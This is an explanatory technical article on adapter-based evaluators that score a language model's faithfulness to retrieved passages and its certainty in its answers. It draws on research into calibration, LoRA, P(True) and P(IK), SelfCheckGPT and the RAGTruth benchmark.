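# Adapter-based evaluators of a language model's faithfulness to its sources and of its certainty

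## What the evaluators judge and how an adapter attaches to a model

An adapter-based evaluator is a small set of extra weights that turns a language model into a checker of its own answers. Language models that answer from documents sometimes add claims the documents do not contain, and these claims usually read as smoothly as the rest. A faithfulness evaluator scores how far the documents support each sentence. A certainty evaluator estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Developers can give either job to a separate judge model, but an adapter is much smaller and runs on the model already in memory. IBM now distributes both kinds for all its Granite 4.1 language models. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes them as functions with a defined input and output. The underlying model, called the base model, stays unchanged.

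Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long a kettle's warranty lasts and whether it covers limescale. A search step fetches two passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One passage reads "The warranty runs for 24 months from the date of purchase." The other gives the address for claims. The base model answers, "The warranty lasts 24 months from purchase. It also covers limescale damage." The first sentence of the answer restates the first passage, but neither passage supports the claim about limescale.

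The faithfulness adapter then receives the question, the passages and the answer with its sentences numbered, and returns a range between 0 and 1 for each sentence, perhaps 0.9 to 1.0 for the first and 0.0 to 0.1 for the second. The certainty adapter writes a single digit, which software converts to a percentage, so a 6 becomes 65%. The kettle example and its scores are invented, but the formats come from *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) by Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, who trained such adapters at IBM for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. In the paper's own example, an answer about the death of the Beach Boys drummer Dennis Wilson similarly takes its first sentence almost word for word from a passage, then adds a theory about shallow-water blackout that appears in none of the passages.

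### Supported, correct, certain

An answer is faithful (some sources say grounded) if the documents supplied with it support it, and correct if it agrees with the facts. If the manufacturer's full terms do cover limescale, the kettle answer's second sentence is correct but unfaithful. If the passage comes from an old leaflet and the term is now 36 months, the first sentence is faithful but wrong. A faithfulness check can detect neither case, because it compares the answer only with the passages.

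Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) measured how often faithfulness and truth differ in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had small models answer 76 questions using Wikipedia passages, split the answers into single claims, and labelled each claim for whether the passages supported it and whether it was true. Of the claims from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 91.0% were true and 62.6% were unfaithful. The prompt asked for half the content to come from the model's own knowledge, so the 62.6% doesn't show how often the model would be unfaithful without that instruction. The results still include many true but unsupported claims that can be used to test a scorer.

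The scorer was AlignScore, a small model that other researchers had trained to rate how well a text supports a claim. The team reported its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. AlignScore reached 0.856 at separating faithful claims from unfaithful ones, but only 0.477 at separating true from false claims among the unfaithful ones. In another test, the team had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as altered dates and places, into half the passages. Rejecting answers by their AlignScore then did slightly worse than rejecting them at random, but the model's own probability for the answer, computed without the passages, was still useful for choosing which answers to reject.

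Mixing up the two criteria also damages the labels that researchers use to test evaluators. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference as two rules for flagging an answer *a* against a reference text *R*:

- by faithfulness, flag *a* if it contains any claim that *R* does not support;
- by factual correctness, flag *a* if *R* contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific claim in it is false.

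The rules give the same verdict on a correct bare answer, a correct answer with a false detail, and a wrong answer, but differ on a correct answer with a true addition. To measure the effect, the team had people label 900 answers for correctness and compared their labels with those of model judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On answers from a Llama model, GPT-5.4 scored 0.306 when its prompt described faithfulness and 0.779 when the prompt described correctness. Under the faithfulness prompt, 110 of its 111 errors were answers that it flagged but the human annotator had passed. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 0.712 to 0.764, so the size of the problem depends on how a given judge interprets the instruction. The references were short answers, which leave more room for true additions than a set of passages would.

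The disagreement over which criterion to use is partly about purpose. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that for fact-checking in RAG, finding false claims matters more than finding unfaithful ones. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the intended target in RAG. The kettle example supports the second view. A shop that must honour its written terms wants the limescale sentence flagged even if it is true, because nobody has shown the customer a term that supports it.

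Whether a document supports a sentence is not always clear-cut. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences whose content appears in the document in equivalent words, sentences that follow from the document without appearing there, and sentences that hold up only with outside knowledge. One claim in the data of Fadeeva and colleagues was that the best time to harvest chestnuts is the 10–30 day ripening window. The passage gave the window but did not call it the best time, and AlignScore gave the claim 0.61. Two people who labelled the same 100 claims for faithfulness agreed on 78, so an evaluator trained or tested on labels of this kind cannot have a perfectly precise target. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, only for cases where the cited text actually caused the answer. The adapters test whether the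 text supports the answer, not whether it caused it.

The IBM adapter estimates certainty as the probability that the answer is correct, given both the documents and whatever the base model learned in training. Certainty can therefore be high when the documents lack the answer. Danilevsky and colleagues list high certainty with low faithfulness among the "puzzling outcomes" of running several checks together, but the definitions allow for it. For example, the base model may have learned this brand's limescale terms in training, which would make 85% certainty compatible with a faithfulness score near zero. The model may also be mistaken about what it learned. "I don't know" can be the right response, yet it gets a very low certainty score because it is not the correct answer to the question. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question-answering agents for companies, similarly counts a response as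 faithful but incorrect when it acknowledges missing evidence and leaves an answerable question unanswered.

High certainty also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *HACK* (2025) found that when models had the right knowledge but still answered wrongly, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which the model assigned its wrong answer a high probability and repeated samples hardly differed in meaning. Both papers used signals read directly from the model, without the training on graded answers that the certainty adapters receive.

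### Measuring an evaluator

Suppose a set contains 25 unsupported sentences, and a checker flags 20 sentences, 15 of which are unsupported. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15/20 or 0.75. Recall is the share of unsupported sentences that the checker finds, here 15/25 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67, and it falls sharply if either one is poor. All three depend on the score at which the checker starts to flag sentences, while AUROC depends only on how the scores rank them.

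A certainty score needs a further test, since users read it as a probability. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. The usual recipe sorts answers into ten equal bands of certainty, takes the gap between average certainty and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers. Say an adapter scores 100 answers:

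| Certainty | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 55% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The adapter is overconfident in the top row and slightly underconfident in the bottom row. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

A checker can have a low ECE without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so ECE and AUROC should be read together. Seventy of these 100 answers are correct, so a checker that assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random guessing. The adapter in the table has a worse ECE but a better AUROC, about 0.62.

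ECE also depends on what counts as success. Fadeeva and colleagues report that AlignScore has an ECE of 0.05 against labels of faithfulness and 0.40 against labels of truth. Its score is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the source supports a claim, but a poor estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

### What the model stores as it reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of an evaluator's computation comes from attention, the component of these layers that updates each token's vector using the tokens before it.

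In an attention layer the model multiplies a token's vector *x* by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to that point by taking dot products, divides the results by the square root of the key's length, and turns them into weights that sum to one (the softmax function). The layer's output is the average of the values under those weights:

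output = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ

When the base model has generated "The warranty lasts" and is predicting the next word, a high attention weight on the tokens "24 months" in the passage brings the number into the answer.

A token never draws on later tokens, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The model computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Activated LoRA* that, with the cache, the attention work for one new token grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, whereas recomputing everything would make it grow with the square of that length. Prefill is the first pass over the input, which fills the cache before the model writes anything. In the kettle example, it covers the question and two short passages. With long reports or a software project in the input, it can cover hundreds of thousands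 of tokens.

### The low-rank update

The usual way to specialise a model is to continue training all its weights, which yields a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation instead. It freezes a weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns. The rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. For an input *x* the layer then computes

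h = Wx + BAx

*A* reduces the input's *k* numbers to *r*, and *B* maps those *r* numbers to *d*, so the adapter can shift the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a task needs fits in so few directions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. A fixed factor, α/*r*, scales the update so that changing the rank requires less retuning. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant, starts from the same equation in different notation.

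The pair holds *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16,777,216 weights, the count is:

| Rank | Numbers in A and B | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 | 0.39% |
| 32 | 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 | 1.56% |

Danilevsky and colleagues used rank 8 for their faithfulness adapter and rank 32 for another that judges whether the passages can answer the question at all. An adapter has one pair of low-rank matrices for every matrix it modifies, and the total stays small. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would take about 354 gigabytes including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

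An operator can add *BA* into *W* once and run the result at the speed of the original model. This suits a model used permanently for one task. An evaluator has to run on the same machine as the unmodified base model, so it is more natural to keep *A* and *B* separate and switch them on for the check.

After a switch from the base model to an ordinary LoRA adapter, the adapted model must pass the whole input through all its layers again, as Greenewald and colleagues point out. The adapter typically modifies the matrices that produce keys and values, so the entries that the base model left in the KV cache are wrong for the adapted model, and the differences feed into every later layer. Checking the kettle answer for faithfulness and then for certainty therefore takes two more prefills of the question, passages and answer to produce a few tokens of verdict. Activated adapters avoid most of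 this repeated processing because they change the weights only from a chosen token onward.

### When a check can run

A check can run before, during or after generation. Before generation, the system has only the question and perhaps some passages. An answerability adapter could detect at this point that neither passage mentions limescale, and the system could search again or decline that part of the question. The certainty adapter can also run before generation. It predicts from the question, with or without documents, how likely the base model is to answer correctly, and the software deletes the score from the text before the base model starts to write.

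An evaluator that runs during generation scores the text as the model writes it. It might stop the kettle answer partway through the limescale sentence, but it would have to judge claims that the model has not finished.

The faithfulness adapter works only after generation, when the evaluator has the complete answer, because it needs finished sentences to compare with the passages. The system can still remove a sentence or ask for another answer if it has not yet shown the first one to the customer.

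## Learning a model's certainty from graded answers, 2022 to 2024

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and on multiple-choice questions these probabilities come close to a certainty score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found the largest well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter, which makes each answer a single token. Most questions come without options, so the model has to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer. "24 months", "two years" and "It runs for two years from purchase" all answer the kettle question. A low probability may therefore mean only that the answer can be worded in many ways.

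Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model a second question with only two possible answers. They also trained a predictor that needs no answer.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues use P(True) to estimate a model's certainty in its answer without changing its weights. The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

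When the proposals were right and wrong options from existing benchmarks, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging answers it had written itself. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Models of every size were also better at grading the answers of smaller models. This may be because a model only writes answers it already rates as plausible, so its own mistakes are hard to detect.

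Putting twenty graded examples in the prompt improved calibration a good deal but improved AUROC less. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks such as trivia and less on code or mathematical word problems. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

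### Predicting success from the question

P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has written anything. This one does require training. For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers and software compared them with the reference. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". A small extra output layer, reading the model's state at the last token of the question, then learned to produce a score *p* that minimises the cross-entropy loss. For this question the loss is

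−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 20/30. Yes-or-no grades are therefore enough to teach a probability, and the later methods depend on this too. The label measures how often the model succeeds, which isn't always the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where picking numbers blindly succeeds about 75% of the time.

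On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. To test how well this calibration generalized to other tasks, the team trained one predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia plus three other tasks. They then tested both predictors on all four tasks and on a set of word problems left out of both training sets. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and a constant score of 50% gets 0.25.

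| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (unseen) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The ranking often carried over to a new task when the calibration did not, as the arithmetic row shows most clearly. A predictor trained only on trivia could rank arithmetic questions very well, but its scores were poor as probabilities. On story completion it gave low scores to everything, which was worse than giving every question 50%. Broader training helped on every task, but on the unseen word problems it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

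P(IK) also changed when the prompt included documents, although training had used questions alone. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt. Relevant articles raised the average score across the trivia set, and short articles raised it more than long ones. Hints for word problems had a similar effect. Wrong hints partly misled the predictor, though scores were lower than with correct hints, and irrelevant hints lowered the score. A relevant but mistaken passage could presumably distort a certainty score in RAG in the same way.

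Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output layer, so the predictor was a second model as large as the first. They also tried having the model write its certainty in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea. IBM's certainty adapter later used a written score.

### Training an adapter on graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA adapter to score finished answers instead of questions alone. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each.

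The team first had each model answer about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, always choosing its most probable next token, so each question got one answer. Multiple-choice answers can be graded by matching the letter. For free-form answers, the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference and the answer, and asked for a yes or no on whether the answer was correct. Searching the answer for the reference text would reject "NYC" where the reference has "New York City", and would accept a rambling answer that happens to contain the right words.

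They compared this grader's grades with those of team members on five subjects. The grader's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for text matching and 4.5 for GPT-4. The error was 14.8 points in anatomy and elementary mathematics. An evaluator trained on such grades learns to predict the grader's verdict, so its calibration can be no better than the grades.

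Predicting the grade is a yes-or-no classification problem. With one answer per question there is no success rate to copy, but the loss works as before across similar cases: if 70% of them have the grade "yes", the best score for them is 0.7. Kapoor and colleagues compared three predictors:

- Probe leaves the base model frozen and trains a small neural network on its last-layer state after it has read the question and answer.
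- LoRA adds an adapter of rank 8 to the same set-up, so that training can also change the states that the small network reads.
- LoRA + Prompt drops the small network. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and the adapter learns to put the right probability on these two tokens.

LoRA + Prompt is essentially P(True) with an adapter trained for the question. Writing *Q* for the question, *Â* for the model's answer and *C* for its grade, the training loss has the form

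−log p(C | Q, Â) + κ · JSD(p₀, p)

The first part rewards a high probability for the correct grade. The second part, with weight κ, penalises the adapted model for moving away from the original model *p₀* in the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the target answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the six models, adding the second part cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It made the adapter's percentages much more accurate, but only slightly improved how well they ranked answers.

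The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version without the options. Kapoor and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, even Probe had better ECE and AUROC than the untrained baselines. On open-ended questions Probe fell behind, and LoRA + Prompt did best. Among the baselines, asking the model to state its certainty as a percentage ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods, but calibration stayed poor even after a correction. Sampling ten answers and measuring how many agreed could give good calibration, but it ranked answers very poorly and required ten generations. Prompting methods on the best untrained model, from a range that included Llama 3, still did clearly worse than the weakest trained model, Llama 2 7B.

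Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the simpler baselines, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. This is probably the paper's most practical finding, because a company can have people who know its subject grade 1,000 answers. More data kept helping, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000 examples. Each training run took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about one to three days.

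The adapters also gave lower certainty to unanswerable questions, and worked on subjects that were rare in training. A harder test used 62 easy coding problems, with no code in the training data. AUROC rose for all three models, for example from 66.2% to 85.1% for Mistral 7B. ECE fell from 70.2% to 21.4% for Mistral 7B but rose slightly for the other two, to 46.4% and 56.1%. Llama 2 7B solved only two problems, so its figures are not very informative. Still, the pattern resembles that in Kadavath and colleagues' table, where ranking carried over more reliably than calibration.

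Training may help newer models less than it helped these older ones. An undated forum post, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, describes a trial of nearly the same method on the later phi4-instruct model with about 20,000 examples. Its preliminary result was "not substantially better than baselines", though one informal trial can't settle the question.

Kapoor and colleagues also had 181 people answer exam questions with help from Mistral 7B, showing most of them a certainty score beside the model's answer. People relied on the model more when a trained score was high, and largely ignored random scores. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and did little for average accuracy. Each condition had about 20 people, and the team called the results preliminary.

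They noted that having to switch weights between answering and scoring was inconvenient. Activated adapters still require this switch but reduce the computation it takes. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-tuning* instead builds uncertainty into the loss used to train the answering model.

Bayesian LoRA methods treat the weights of an adapter as uncertain and estimate how much this affects the fine-tuned model's own predictions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) estimates the uncertainty around weights that ordinary training has already found, while *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) draws several versions of part of the adapter and averages their predictions. The resulting model is more cautious on tasks such as multiple-choice reasoning but, unlike an adapter-based evaluator, doesn't read and judge finished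 answers.

### Whether a model has to judge itself

A certainty predictor might succeed by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design and similar ability but different training data. They compared the models' P(IK) scores on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. A's scores averaged 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's scores averaged 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on the others. The scores therefore contain a small amount of information specific to each model.

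The team then trained each model to predict the other's successes. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's successes, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, trained on graded answers from Llama 2 7B, predicted which of those answers were correct better than Llama 2 7B did. They concluded that these certainty estimates are probably not specific to the model that wrote the answer. However, Mistral is the more capable model, so its greater knowledge could outweigh any advantage Llama has in judging itself. Kadavath and colleagues compared a more closely matched pair and found that one model had a small advantage in judging its own answers and the other had none.

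Two further experiments by Kapoor and colleagues help explain what the predictors learn. In one, they kept the grades but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the predictor could learn only from the question. This predictor did about as well as Probe, and much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained with the real answers. In the other, they trained a classifier on general-purpose text embeddings, which contain no information about the answering model's internal state, and it was also competitive with Probe. Much of what Probe detects may be the difficulty of the question. The adapter also learns to judge whether the answer fits the question.

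The checker needs graded answers from the model it will score, but it can be a different model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this would allow certainty scores for closed models available only through an interface. So cost is a stronger reason than self-knowledge for putting the certainty adapter on the base model. Relying on one model's graded answers becomes a problem when an operator replaces that model with a newer version.

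### Choosing a temperature for a new task

The simplest fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides each of a model's raw output scores by a positive number τ, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the score for "yes" is 3 higher than the score for "no". Without scaling, the softmax gives "yes" a probability of 95%. With τ = 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. A temperature below 1 would raise the probability above 95%.

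Temperature scaling never changes which option is the most probable, so accuracy stays the same. If every answer in a set gets the same temperature τ, their yes-or-no scores also keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature can only correct the percentages, but sometimes that is enough. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes a model a helpful assistant. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

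Researchers usually choose the temperature τ that maximizes the total log-probability of the correct labels on a set of labelled examples. Kapoor and colleagues did this with 2,000 examples held back from their training mix. But a new task often has no labels, and the coding results suggest that a temperature chosen on old tasks may not suit it.

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict the temperature from unlabelled questions. The language model reads each question *x* and produces its final internal state φ(x). The network ψ turns this state into a positive number, and the average over the *N* questions available from the task is the temperature:

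τ = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(φ(xₙ))

The team trained the network on labelled data from many other tasks. They adjusted ψ so that the temperature it predicted for each task gave the correct answers a high probability, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. The language model stayed frozen. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct, as Kadavath and colleagues had, and calibrated the "yes" or "no". The training labels for these answers came from word overlap with the reference, which is cruder than grading by a language model.

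The table gives the average ECE for Llama 2 Chat 7B on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and on MRQA, a collection of free-form question-answering datasets. The network was never tested on a task used to train it.

| Method | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| Certainty stated in words | 0.315 | 0.130 |
| One temperature from the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
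| Temperature from the task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

Thermometer reduced calibration error on all 57 MMLU subjects and slowed the model by only about 0.5%. A network trained with the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models in the same family. But on free-form questions it was barely better than a single temperature carried over from other tasks, and on BIG-bench, a more varied collection, the difference between the two was within noise for this model. Ordinary temperature scaling did as well on MMLU when it had about thirty labelled examples from the new task. Thermometer is therefore most useful for developers who can't predict what questions users will ask, such as a company that publishes a general-purpose evaluator.

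Several of Thermometer's creators worked at IBM Research, including Kristjan Greenewald, who went on to lead the work on activated adapters. IBM later trained its certainty adapter to reproduce scores calibrated by Thermometer, so the adapter could give a corrected percentage without a separate scaling step.

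## Checking answers against their sources, from separate detectors to an adapter, 2023 to 2025

A certainty adapter can learn from one yes-or-no grade per answer. Judging faithfulness requires finer labels, because an answer may contain nine supported sentences and one invented one, and telling them apart requires comparing the answer with the source passages. Researchers first built faithfulness checkers outside the base model. Some prompted a large model to compare the answer with its sources, and others trained a small classifier on pairs of sentences. A third group sampled the same model repeatedly and looked for disagreement among the samples, and a fourth fine-tuned a whole model as a detector. IBM trained its faithfulness adapter on labels from a small classifier, then compared the adapter with the other kinds of checker.

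### Prompted models and entailment classifiers

The easiest check to set up is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge the generated text against its source. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, prompting it to judge only whether a summary was consistent with its source document. The method needs no training data, and a developer can change the criterion by editing the prompt.

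But every check requires another call to a large model, and that model's own knowledge can affect its verdict. In *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024) give both as reasons their team at IBM preferred small classifiers. In the kettle example, a judge model that has learned the manufacturer's real terms might accept the limescale sentence even though neither passage supports it.

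The small classifiers come from research on entailment. An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency checks, uses the source as the premise, the generated text as the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment as the score. The passage "The warranty runs for 24 months from the date of purchase" implies the answer's first sentence but neither implies nor contradicts the claim about limescale, so that claim is neutral and gets a low score.

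These classifiers usually learn from short texts. According to *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), the premises in widely used training sets average 16 to 80 tokens, while the documents in two benchmarks for faithfulness average 439 and 2,566. *SummaC* (2021) therefore splits both texts into sentences and has the classifier score every pair. Each summary sentence keeps its best score, and the average of these is the score of the summary. With source sentences *dᵢ*, *M* summary sentences *sⱼ* and entailment probability *e*, the simplest version is

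score = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ)

A tool for finding unsupported sentences has to report a separate score for each sentence, because an average can hide a low one. If the two kettle sentences get best scores of 0.97 and 0.03, their average of 0.50 suggests a problem. But if the answer had nine sentences at 0.97 and one at 0.03, the average would be 0.88 and the invented sentence would be easy to miss.

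Splitting the source also causes problems when a claim draws on several passages. "You can send claims to the Leeds address for 24 months" might combine one passage's time limit with another's address, so no single source sentence implies it. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* reports that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine several source sentences. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window. Splitting the answer can also remove context. "It also covers limescale damage" doesn't mention a warranty, so a classifier given only that sentence can't identify what "it" refers to.

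### Agreement among repeated samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a check that needs neither a source document nor access to the model's probabilities. If a model has learned a fact, repeated answers to the same question should agree on it. If it made the fact up, they will probably differ. The method samples *N* further answers with some randomness and compares every sentence of the original answer with each of them. In the most accurate variant, a language model says whether sample *n* supports sentence *i*. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

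S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

A sentence that 18 of 20 samples fail to support scores 0.9. A high score here means the sentence is probably invented, while IBM's adapter uses high scores to indicate support.

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Each method was scored on how well it picked out the accurate sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score 27.0, the percentage of sentences that were accurate. The average probability that GPT-3 had given its own tokens scored 54.0, the prompted variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1, and a variant with an entailment classifier scored 66.1.

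The prompted variant takes a lot of computation. Passages in this set average eight sentences, so with 20 samples the check needs 20 more generations and 160 yes-or-no questions per passage. With only four samples, the scores' correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only slightly, from 78.3 to 76.5. The entailment variant avoids the 160 calls to a large model but still needs the samples.

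In RAG, the method has a more basic weakness because it doesn't compare the answer with the passages. A base model that has learned that kettle warranties usually cover limescale may add that claim to all 20 samples, and the sentence will then get a perfect score. Agreement among samples is therefore closer to a certainty score than to a test of faithfulness.

Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompted variant's correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9, and the entailment variant's rose from 74.1 to 78.8. If a good source is available, comparing the answer with it is more accurate and takes less computation than comparing the answer with 20 sampled answers.

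### How people labelled RAGTruth

Comparing these methods fairly requires real answers with reliable labels. Many earlier collections contained errors that researchers had provoked or written on purpose, which can differ from the errors models make in normal use. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead gave ordinary prompts to six models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the three chat versions of Llama 2) and paid people to mark the unsupported words in the answers.

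The prompts covered 2,965 inputs from three tasks: answering questions, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data, and summarising news. Each model answered once per input, for a total of 17,790 answers. For the first task, the team chose 989 questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a large public set of search questions, and kept three retrieved passages for each. The team instructed the models to rely strictly on the passages and to reply with a fixed sentence if the passages did not contain the answer.

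Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked each answer independently, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of marked spans. They classified each span as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. One evident conflict was in an answer about ultrasound scans, where the model wrote weeks 20 to 32 but the source recommended weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. One subtle baseless addition was "cooked onions", where the source recipe said to stir in onions.

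RAGTruth also counts unsupported additions as errors when they may well be true. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often get detailed facts wrong and that developers of RAG systems usually forbid unsupported facts. They gave these additions an extra label so that others could apply a different rule. In the question-answering part, 846 of the 2,927 marked spans (29%) have this label. RAGTruth therefore tests faithfulness as IBM's adapter defines it, and a checker that looks for false statements would miss many of the marked spans.

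Of the answers to questions, 29.1% had at least one marked span. The share was 4.9% for GPT-4 and 51.6% for the smallest Llama. Unsupported spans were more common near the end of an answer than at the beginning, as in the kettle example.

The team set aside 150 inputs from each task for testing, which gives 900 test answers to questions. Researchers have kept using RAGTruth despite the age of its models. *LUMINA* (2025) tested its detector on RAGTruth and on answers from the newer Llama 3 8B that other researchers had added to it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also used RAGTruth.

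### A whole model trained as a detector

Niu and colleagues used the remaining answers to fine-tune all the weights of Llama 2 13B. They trained the model to write out the unsupported spans in an answer, given the answer and its source. Training took one pass through the data on four A100 GPUs. For comparison, the team prompted GPT-4 Turbo to list the same kinds of span.

The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 78.7 across the three tasks when judging whether an answer contained any unsupported span, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was much weaker on news summaries, where it missed 45% of the faulty ones. Both models were worse at locating the exact unsupported words. Measured by overlapping characters, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 52.7 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 28.3.

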